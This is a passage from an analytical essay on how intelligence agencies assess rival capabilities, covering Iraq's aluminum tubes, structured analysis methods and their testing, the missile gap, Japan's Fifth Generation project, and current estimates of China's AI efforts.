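| Alloy | Suitable | Suitable, and Iraq had already used it in the Nasser 81 |
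| Diameter and wall thickness | Workable, but too narrow and probably too thick | An exact match for the Nasser 81 |
| Quantity | Enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, when 10,000 to 14,000 could supply a bomb a year | Armies use up rockets in large numbers |
| Precision required | Less than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed | More than seemed necessary |
| Other purchases | Iraq would need hundreds of thousands of other special parts, and nobody saw it seeking them | No such parts needed |
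| Secrecy | Surprisingly little | Little needed |

The row on other purchases comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. The remark about secrecy comes from the State Department's intelligence bureau, whose dissent the Carnegie Endowment reprints.

The alloy did little to show whether the order was for rocket bodies or centrifuge rotors, since rocket makers in 14 other countries used it too. The dimensions were far better evidence. A country ordering bodies for a rocket it already makes will almost always ask for that rocket's exact size, while a country ordering centrifuge rotors would match that size only by coincidence or to disguise their purpose.

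Analysts at the Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, saw this by August 2001, when they circulated the Nasser 81's dimensions within the government and judged that the tubes were more likely for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, agreed. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges.

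The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which combined the agencies' views, said with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of this. The agencies that intercept communications and study satellite images sided with the CIA and DIA, but they probably added little knowledge of rotors or rockets to the majority.

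After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear program after 1991. They concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

### Why the wrong explanation won

The false positive on Iraq grew partly out of an earlier false negative. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a far larger program than they had suspected. Analysts who remembered this were determined not to be fooled again, and by 2002 some of them wanted proof that Iraq had no program.

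They also relied on the wrong experts. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 and said they had never received the Energy Department's report.

The CIA passed up an easy chance to check whether Iraq's tubes were meant for rockets. Iraq had copied its Nasser 81 rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. In early September 2002 the agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

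All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many CIA and DIA analysts gave this agreement too much weight. It showed only that a centrifuge program was possible. The tubes exactly matched those used in the Nasser 81 rocket, so rockets were still far more likely.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The CIA called this a cover story, and so treated evidence for rockets as a sign of deception. Deception was possible, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before. But a claim that any evidence can confirm doesn't help analysts decide between explanations. The head of Iraq's former enrichment program later pointed out that rockets would have been a poor cover story, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

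Testing the tubes didn't help much either. In January 2003 the first results from the CIA's contractors suggested that the tubes were too weak for centrifuges. After the CIA questioned their method, the contractors supplied corrected data. The CIA took this as proof that the tubes could spin at 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Energy Department was unconvinced. Even a perfect test would have shown only whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges.

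For years it was unclear why Iraq had asked for tubes more precise than a rocket seemed to need. The CIA took the precision as a sign that the tubes were for centrifuges. Postwar investigators heard that some engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate, and that others wanted to look effective in front of a demanding boss. Few analysts in Washington would have guessed those reasons. An innocent explanation can include odd details, so an oddity supports the alarming explanation only if it fits that explanation better than the innocent one. The precision did not fit the centrifuge explanation well, because Iraq would have had to rework the tubes to use them in centrifuges, making the original precision pointless.

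The Energy Department had the best technical experts and was right about the tubes, but it still accepted the prevailing assumption that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It cited other purchases and reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. One of its analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the program.

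The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar conclusion about the tubes in July 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee relied on information the agencies had before the war. Both inquiries benefited from hindsight, but Iraq had declared the rocket tubes to inspectors in 1996, so the decisive evidence was available.

### What reached the president and the public

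The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau recorded their objections in the estimate, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed. These doubts were less prominent in shorter documents such as the president's daily intelligence briefing, whose brief articles under headlines left little room for them. The commission also found that repeated articles gave the impression of growing evidence even when they came from the same source.

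The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that studied the tubes, wrote that when senior officials first discussed them publicly in September 2002, they spoke as if nobody had doubts. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the Energy Department's analysts were effectively shut out of the process.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The institute reported that several analysts felt under pressure not to speak publicly. Both can be true, because the commission examined what analysts wrote and the institute described what they could say publicly. The commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

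### The American standards for analysis

The main written remedy is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US intelligence agencies adopted in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and say when a judgment has changed. Had it applied in 2002, analysts would have had to tell readers how little evidence there was apart from the tubes.

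The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. So when the agencies said in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a particular AI strategy, they were claiming a probability of at least 95%. A fixed scale would have helped Kennedy, but it can also obscure a warning. Analysts would call the secret project with a 14% probability "very unlikely", and a busy official might stop reading there, even though 14% was above the 10% threshold for action. Analysts could avoid this problem by giving the number instead.

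A study by Marcoci and colleagues, described in the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, found that individual raters were unreliable at judging whether a report met the standards, and that a dependable rating took at least three raters. Even a report that follows every rule about explaining a judgment can be wrong.

### Competing hypotheses, step by step

The best-known structured method is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts using ACH compare all the plausible explanations at once instead of testing only the one they favor.

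In the version that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested, there are eight steps. An analyst first lists the hypotheses, then the important evidence. The third step is to put both in a table and rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). For the chip stockpile, the table might look like this:

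| Evidence | Secret frontier project | National cloud service | Reserve against export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country bought far more chips than its companies need | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Its best-known researchers stopped publishing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Most of the chips are installed and running | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| The links between chips are too slow for a large training run | −2 | +1 | 0 |
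| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses, in this case the purchase itself. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it, here the cloud service, ranks first.

In the sixth step, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two ratings. Here it depends on the information about slow links. If that came from an outdated brochure and the analyst drops it, the secret project has no negative ratings and moves into first place. The last two steps are to report the conclusions and to list future signs that would change them, such as an order for faster networking equipment.

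The table makes the reasoning visible, so a colleague can challenge a single rating. But the method has serious weaknesses as a way to estimate probabilities, because it leaves out base rates and discards the positive ratings.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that, among countries that buy this many chips, 5% have a secret project, 60% are building a cloud service and 35% want a reserve. Researchers go quiet in 60%, 20% and 40% of these cases respectively, and most of the chips are running in 90%, 90% and 10%. If the two signs are independent within each group, the calculation is:

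- secret project: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.027
- cloud service: 0.60 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108
- reserve: 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.014

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives probabilities of about 18%, 72% and 9%. But without the row about slow links, ACH ranks the secret project first, so an analyst could follow the method correctly and still produce a false positive.

Because analysts rate each piece of evidence separately, they may also overlook a cause that several pieces share, such as fear of export controls. The method works best when only one hypothesis can be true, but a government can both build a cloud service and train a frontier model on part of it.

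Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) might have helped with Iraq's aluminum tubes by forcing analysts to compare the rocket and centrifuge explanations directly. But the Army's experts did not know the rocket's dimensions, so their analysis would have lacked the most important evidence. Even with those dimensions, an analyst who thought the rocket explanation was a cover story could have rated an exact match with the rocket as consistent with centrifuges.

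### Testing the method on analysts

Laws and policies spread structured methods long before anyone tested them properly. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies followed the common sense of respected insiders, and that some of the agencies' practices may make analysis worse.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked 50 British intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a detained man in an invented case belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and age. Half had just learned ACH and had to use it. The others could work as they liked. The researchers compared both groups' estimates with probabilities calculated using Bayes' rule.

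The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the method helped. ACH did make analysts much better at recognizing which facts were useful, but their answers were no more accurate. A likely reason is that the method then required them to ignore the support those facts gave.

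The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. People who consider one possibility at a time tend to give each too high a probability. An AI analyst who separately estimates the chances of a secret project, smuggling and a hidden military model could overestimate all three in the same way.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) looked again at how the same 50 analysts had used the information. Those using ACH were less likely to take into account the base rates, which were the sizes of the tribes. The chip table was misleading because it left out base rates.

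Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested the British government's version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), using a scenario adapted from the prewar intelligence on Iraq. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. The study was small, with only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it can't rule one out. People's view of a piece of information depended most on whether they suspected deception, as with Iraq's aluminum tubes.

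Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a more realistic task in which the evidence varied in reliability. Their 227 participants' probabilities were no more consistent with each other when they used ACH. Together, the experiments give little reason to expect that ACH makes estimates more accurate. It may still be useful as a record of why analysts reached a conclusion, but the experiments did not measure that.

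### Correcting and pooling the answers

Mandel and colleagues had more success adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so they would subtract five points from each. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 9.

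Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, which is less than the average analyst's error even after the correction. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing extreme answers. But pooling also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which did not happen with random answers, so the analysts did contribute some knowledge.

Most of the reduction in error came with groups of only two or three, so an agency would need only a few analysts per question, not 50, as long as they think separately before they compare answers. Averaging the two rocket analysts' judgments at the National Ground Intelligence Center would not have helped, because both lacked the same fact.

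The experiment also left out the hardest parts of a real assessment. The analysts knew how common each trait was in each tribe, and they had to assume that the man had answered truthfully. An analyst assessing a rival's AI capability has no reliable figures for how often countries with secret projects hoard chips, and the rival may lie. The participants had worked as analysts for only 14 months on average, so the results may not apply to experienced specialists working in teams.

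### Red teams and the outsiders of 1976

A red team is a group assigned to attack a conclusion or think like the rival. In 2002, a red team could have asked how Iraq would order aluminum tubes if it wanted them only for rockets. Red teams are most useful when they have full access to the evidence and no reason to prefer a particular answer.

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders write their own estimates of Soviet power from the agency's secret files. The most famous panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It accused the CIA's analysts of mirror imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do, because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted mainly to deter a nuclear war. Team B thought Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win one.

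The criticism had some basis, since American estimates in the 1960s had been too low about the growth of the Soviet missile force. But the organizers had chosen panel members who already took a gloomy view of Soviet aims, and the panel overestimated Soviet capabilities instead. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one.

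The CIA's own estimate that year became more pessimistic, and later reviews found that American estimates from this period had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernize. Team B replaced one untested assumption about Soviet aims with another, though it could claim to have corrected mirror imaging.

A government that wanted outside advice on China's AI could avoid this by appointing two panels with opposing views and giving them the same evidence. Each panel should also write down what it expects testers to find in the next Chinese models. The government could then see within a year which panel's predictions were closer to the test results, which Team B's readers could not do.

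### How accurate real intelligence forecasts are

The failures over Iraq and Cuba are famous because they were unusual and had serious consequences, so they are a poor guide to how often analysts are wrong. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from real Canadian intelligence reports, on events such as whether two countries would go to war within six months. The wording of forecasts was converted to probabilities. For example, according to Policy Options, "very unlikely" counted as one in ten and "almost certain" as nine in ten.

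The analysts were good at discrimination, giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. They were also well calibrated, so events they called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, since they were right more often than their cautious wording implied. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts. It found the same skill and underconfidence, and no sign that the good results were mainly due to easy questions.

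*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found nearly the opposite among about 2,000 national security officials, who were strongly overconfident. Both results may be right, because Friedman's officials answered a quick series of questions alone, while the Canadian forecasts came from specialists whose colleagues had reviewed their reports. An official who reads a careful assessment may therefore be more certain of its conclusion than the analyst who wrote it.

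An agency with underconfident analysts can improve its forecasts by making them more extreme, for example by turning 80% into 90%. If its analysts who cover AI are overconfident, the same correction would increase their errors. Agencies have to track the accuracy of their forecasts to know whether their analysts are underconfident or overconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organizations do not do this.

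Even the Canadian record is weak evidence of how accurately analysts can assess a hidden AI system, because they eventually learn whether a war broke out but may never learn whether a suspicion about a secret model was right. Analysts could build a record by predicting things they can check, such as an upcoming model's score on a held-out benchmark. Accurate predictions would make their other judgments more credible, though finding a secret project is a different skill.

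### Forecasting contests and AI forecasters

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting contests in which five university groups predicted hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the groups could use any method and the most accurate group won. The contests produced "superforecasters", volunteers with exceptionally good records.

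AI systems have now caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had matched them on its own evolving set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in the tournament, which had hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

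An agency could use such a system as a cheap second opinion on every estimate. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers don't yet know how well this success carries over to less conventional questions. One such question is whether a rival has a hidden model. Agencies that consulted similar systems might also make the same mistake. Brenner warns that agreement within a government makes surprise more likely.

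### Why general skepticism is no cure

Distrusting every alarming claim about AI because of the tubes case would have worked badly in the past two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, by a small margin.

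Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

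Todd's scoring exaggerates how often forecasters misjudged, because it counts as separate failures many forecasts that were wrong for the same reason. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not expect the faster trend to last. They were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on employment and economic output.

Forecasts for a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, the hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. This underestimate is worrying for security agencies because hacking is among the abilities they most need to anticipate.

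These forecasts were about the best AI anywhere, while a capability assessment is about a particular rival. Faster AI progress makes it more likely that China's next model will be much better than its last one, but it is weak evidence that China has overtaken the United States or is hiding an exceptional system. An official could have underestimated AI progress while overestimating China's capabilities. More skepticism about both would have led the official to underestimate AI progress even further.

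## How overestimates shape budgets and policy

An official who overestimates a rival may spend public money on a threat that doesn't exist. This is hard to show because governments usually have several reasons for spending. Researchers can help establish it by comparing what a government planned before an alarming estimate with what it ordered afterwards, and by checking whether it cut back once it learned that the estimate was wrong.

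### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. In December American intelligence agencies wrote a special estimate of the Soviet missile program. A CIA history (1975) treats this estimate as the start of the missile-gap controversy. Until late 1961, the agencies had little information on how many missiles the Soviet Union was putting into service.

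Their forecasts rose quickly. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* quotes the 1957 and 1958 estimates. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives the forecast by Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief.

| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Joint estimate | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
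| November 1959 | Air Force intelligence | 50 by mid-1960, 250 by mid-1961, 500 by mid-1962, 800 by mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |

The real number was four, according to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*. Even the corrected estimate of September 1961 was too high.

The wording of the August 1958 estimate helps explain how the gap grew. The agencies wrote that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 missiles in 1960. They were judging what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave the order, and nobody in Washington knew whether it had. A senator who heard "500 missiles by 1962" could easily mistake it for a prediction.

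Analysts also estimated how many missiles Soviet planners would need. They explained in a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, that the result was very sensitive to differences between their assumptions and the Soviet planners'. The Soviet planners did see things differently. Their first ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, so they built only a few and waited for a better one.

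Day writes that Air Force analysts thought there could be hundreds of Soviet ICBMs, while CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen. The Air Force analysts had a stake in the estimate because their service would operate most of the American missiles bought in response.

Satellite photographs eventually settled the question. In January 1961, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites themselves. Military Wiki describes Gilpatric as a strong believer in the missile gap. The Soviet missile's launchers were large and easy to spot, but the two men found none. In February, McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

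The official estimate took another seven months to catch up. Corona brought back more pictures that summer, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, supplied documents on the program's difficulties. A second Weapons and Warfare article explains that this material had little immediate effect because it so sharply contradicted what analysts expected and they were not yet sure they could trust Penkovsky.

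### What the gap did to American missile orders

The United States would have built ICBMs even without a missile gap. The Atlas missile had been a top national priority since 1955, and the Navy was already developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The Soviet test was also real, and it meant that American bombers might one day have very little warning of an attack. Part of the response was therefore necessary and overdue, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* acknowledges.

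The false part of the estimate probably affected how many missiles the country bought and how fast. President Eisenhower's last plans provided for 19 Polaris submarines and about 540 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM that crews could launch almost at once. In March 1961 John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, asked Congress for 29 submarines and double the Minuteman production capacity. The country ended up with 41 submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

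Each submarine carried 16 missiles, so the final force had about 810 more missiles than Eisenhower had planned, nearly half of the total. This figure only roughly measures the effect of the missile gap. It is too high if Eisenhower's successor would have ordered more missiles anyway, and Kennedy did have another reason to, since he wanted a force that could survive a surprise attack. The figure also omits the missiles that Eisenhower himself added to his plans during the scare.

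The timing also counts against the idea that overestimates alone drove the missile buildup. McNamara had seen the photographs before Kennedy made the March request, and the September estimate arrived well before the Pentagon settled on 1,000 Minutemen. By then the administration knew there was no missile gap. But Kennedy had made promises during the campaign, and the Air Force was asking for far more than 1,000.

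In a 1967 speech described in a third Weapons and Warfare article, McNamara said that when he took office, the Soviet Union had few missiles but had the technology and industry to build many more, and the United States could not be sure of its intentions. So he bought missiles as insurance. He said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Moscow's plans, but he still thought the decision was justified at the time. His decision threshold was low enough that he acted on a danger he did not consider certain. Spending justified this way is hard to cut, because even after satellites find no missiles, the rival still has the factories to build them.

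Officials have disagreed about how much blame the analysts deserve. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA said that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and pointed to the effect of Soviet rocket successes on everyone from estimators to the public. The agency was defending its own work, but its argument had some merit. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed Kennedy on the differing estimates in July 1960, so Kennedy campaigned on the large numbers after hearing that they were disputed. Eisenhower could have weakened Kennedy's claim by releasing what his spy planes had found, but he refused to reveal the source.

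The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) challenged the lesson that many people drew from the missile gap. He calculated that American analysts had expected a gap for about three years, then underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer. He also found that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its 1956–61 level, so the missile gap did not start an endless rise in spending. But total spending could fall even if the country bought too many missiles, so his figures don't show that the missile orders were the right size.

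### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build what it called Fifth Generation computers. The machines were to run many processors in parallel and use logical rules to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners hoped that people would eventually be able to talk to the machines and use them to translate languages and get expert advice.

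Western observers had good reason to take this seriously, because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips after a similar government project. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the whole computer industry. But when the book appeared, the project was about a year old and had produced very little, so the alarm was based on a plan.

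The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. Japan spent roughly $400 million on the Fifth Generation over a similar period, so the American response cost more than twice as much as the project that helped justify it.

Some version of the program would likely have existed without the Japanese announcement. DARPA had paid for AI research since the 1960s. Its computing managers already wanted a larger program, and President Reagan's military buildup made it a good time to ask for one. The announcement gave them an argument that Congress found easy to understand, and it probably brought the money sooner and in larger amounts.

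Japan's project affected Britain more directly. A British delegation attended the October 1981 conference in Tokyo where Japan presented its plans, and the government then asked a committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom to propose a response. The Alvey program began in 1983 and cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid about £200 million and industry paid the rest. Britain had cut back AI research after a critical official review in 1973, so the program would probably not have been funded without the Japanese project.

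None of the three programs achieved its main aim. Japanese engineers built parallel machines that performed logical deductions very quickly, but ordinary computers were improving so fast that few customers wanted specialized ones. The ministry gave the software away in 1992. DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly but was far from able to scout a battlefield. The Alvey program did not make British computer companies competitive.

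Some of the money produced useful results, and the research, unlike the missiles, threatened nobody. DARPA's program advanced parallel computing and speech recognition, and Alvey rebuilt British AI research and got universities and companies to work together. A false alarm about a rival can therefore pay for useful research, which may be one reason researchers seldom argue against such alarms.

### Chinese AI spending

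In 2018 an Air Force general said that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. People in Washington often cited similar figures, usually to argue that the United States should spend more.

In December 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET went through Chinese government budget documents and funding programs and estimated how much of each went to AI research. Their total for 2018 was $2.0 to $8.4 billion, with $1.7 to $5.7 billion for civilian research and $0.3 to $2.7 billion for military research. This was roughly what the American government planned to spend on such research in 2020.

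The general's $70 billion was a forecast for all AI spending, while Acharya and Arnold counted only government money for research and development in a single year, so different definitions may explain part of the gap. Acharya and Arnold also called their findings provisional, and the military range is wide because China publishes so little. Even so, the top of their range is far below the tens of billions a year that many people in Washington attributed to the Chinese government.

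The correction doesn't seem to have slowed American spending. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China's AI spending was three times that of the United States.

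Inflated figures for China explain at most part of the increase. AI also improved a great deal in those three years, and the war in Ukraine gave armies reasons to buy drones and software. The Chinese spending figures probably mattered most as an argument for purchases that the Pentagon already wanted.

An estimate can also speed up a purchase within months. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed several drones meant to fly beside fighter jets. *Mutually automated destruction* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites three American officials who said that the Pentagon then concluded its own program was behind, and that officials pressed companies to do more. The American company Anduril started producing a similar drone in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. The Air Force had chosen Anduril for the program well before the parade, so the parade can explain at most the earlier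 start. Outsiders still don't know whether the Pentagon's conclusion was right.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. This new proposal topped the commission's annual recommendations. The commission also asked for long-term government contracts with AI and data center companies, and top priority for AI supplies in defense procurement.

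Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, searched the report for evidence of this. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend an American race to AGI. Lovely found summaries of China's wish to lead in AI and withstand American restrictions, but no evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI.

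China's 2017 AI plan sets the often-quoted goal of leading the world by 2030, and a target of 1 trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry in that year. Lovely converts this to about $190 billion and compares it with a commercial forecast of $224 billion for the American market. The Chinese government would presumably have set a higher target if it had expected to own a machine smarter than any human.

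Later Chinese documents support the same conclusion. Transformer reports that the government's main AI strategy, AI Plus, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI in industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

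Public plans can't rule out a secret program. But moving most of a country's best chips to one project would be hard to hide from the chips' current users, so the lack of any visible move is better evidence against one than the wording of a plan. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, do say they want to build AGI, and the commissioners could have made a fair case that Chinese *companies* were pursuing it with much less money than American ones. Helberg's claim about China as a whole went further than the evidence in the report, though Lovely does not say it was false.

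### Is fear of China's AI the new missile gap?

Critics of American AI policy now often compare it with the missile gap. Vagle (October 2026) argued in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think a slower American pace would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had objected years earlier to calling the competition an arms race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) published a warning about talk of an "AI gap" with China. It cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who pointed out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to copy something nobody can do.

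Set out in steps, the comparison is:

1. The United States spent heavily in response to a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.
2. Its fear of China's AI comes from the same kind of inference, from factories, plans and boasts to a finished capability.
3. American policy toward China's AI is therefore an overreaction.

The history in step 1 is sound, with the qualification that the United States would have bought many of the missiles anyway.

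Step 2 is true of only some beliefs about China. American analysts in 1959 could not examine Soviet missiles or count them directly. Today anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, and CAISI, UK AISI and private groups have done so many times. They mostly find that Chinese models lag American ones by several months. The belief that Chinese models are close behind therefore comes from measurement, which makes the missile gap a poor comparison for it.

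The comparison with Soviet missile estimates works much better for claims that nobody can test. Carlos Perez, an intelligence specialist at the security firm TrustedSec, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that China has models it doesn't release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. Beliefs about those models, about the Chinese army's progress with AI, and about whether Beijing wants to build AGI all depend on inference, as do forecasts. The missile estimates of 1958 and 1959 were mostly about future years. A claim that China will overtake the United States by 2030 because it has more electricity has the same form as a claim that Soviet factories could build 500 missiles.

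Electricity shows how such an inference fails. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that China lacks the advanced chips needed to use more power for computing.

In 1960 many Americans believed that their country was falling behind, but today the president and the main AI companies say that it is ahead and argue about how to keep its lead. Disproving a Chinese lead in the best models would therefore change few minds in Washington, because few officials claim that there is one.

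Step 3 does not follow from the other two, even where the comparison fits. A government can reasonably guard against a threat that probably doesn't exist, as McNamara said he had done. Some policies also require stronger evidence than others. A Manhattan Project would require much better evidence that China is racing than a program to test every new Chinese model would, because testing costs little and is useful whoever is ahead.

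Underestimates also do harm, which the missile-gap comparison tends to obscure. American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were too low for years, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Officials who had learned from the missile gap to distrust every warning would have been wrong for most of the 1960s. DeepSeek's R1 was a more recent surprise of this kind.

A *Foreign Policy* article from autumn 2026 uses the missile gap to criticize how Washington measures the AI race. According to a summary by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, the article says the Air Force forecast 500 Soviet missiles by 1960 based on what Soviet factories could produce. It warns that Washington may now be making a deeper mistake by tracking which country has the best model, while Beijing cares more about how widely people use AI.

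The article has some evidence that China is doing well on this measure. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than the rest of the world combined. In mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were Chinese. AI Plus aims for 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages refer to.

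Some of these numbers need the same caution as the missile estimates. A target is only a plan, most industrial robots don't run on advanced AI, and OpenRouter's customers are developers who care a lot about price. But the article still raises a problem for anyone who uses the missile gap to argue that the United States should relax. If Washington is watching the wrong measure, it could be overestimating China on one question while underestimating it on another.

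### Export controls

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as a way to widen the gap between the two countries by restricting China's supply of compute while American industrial policy expands the supply at home. The policy does not assume that China is ahead.

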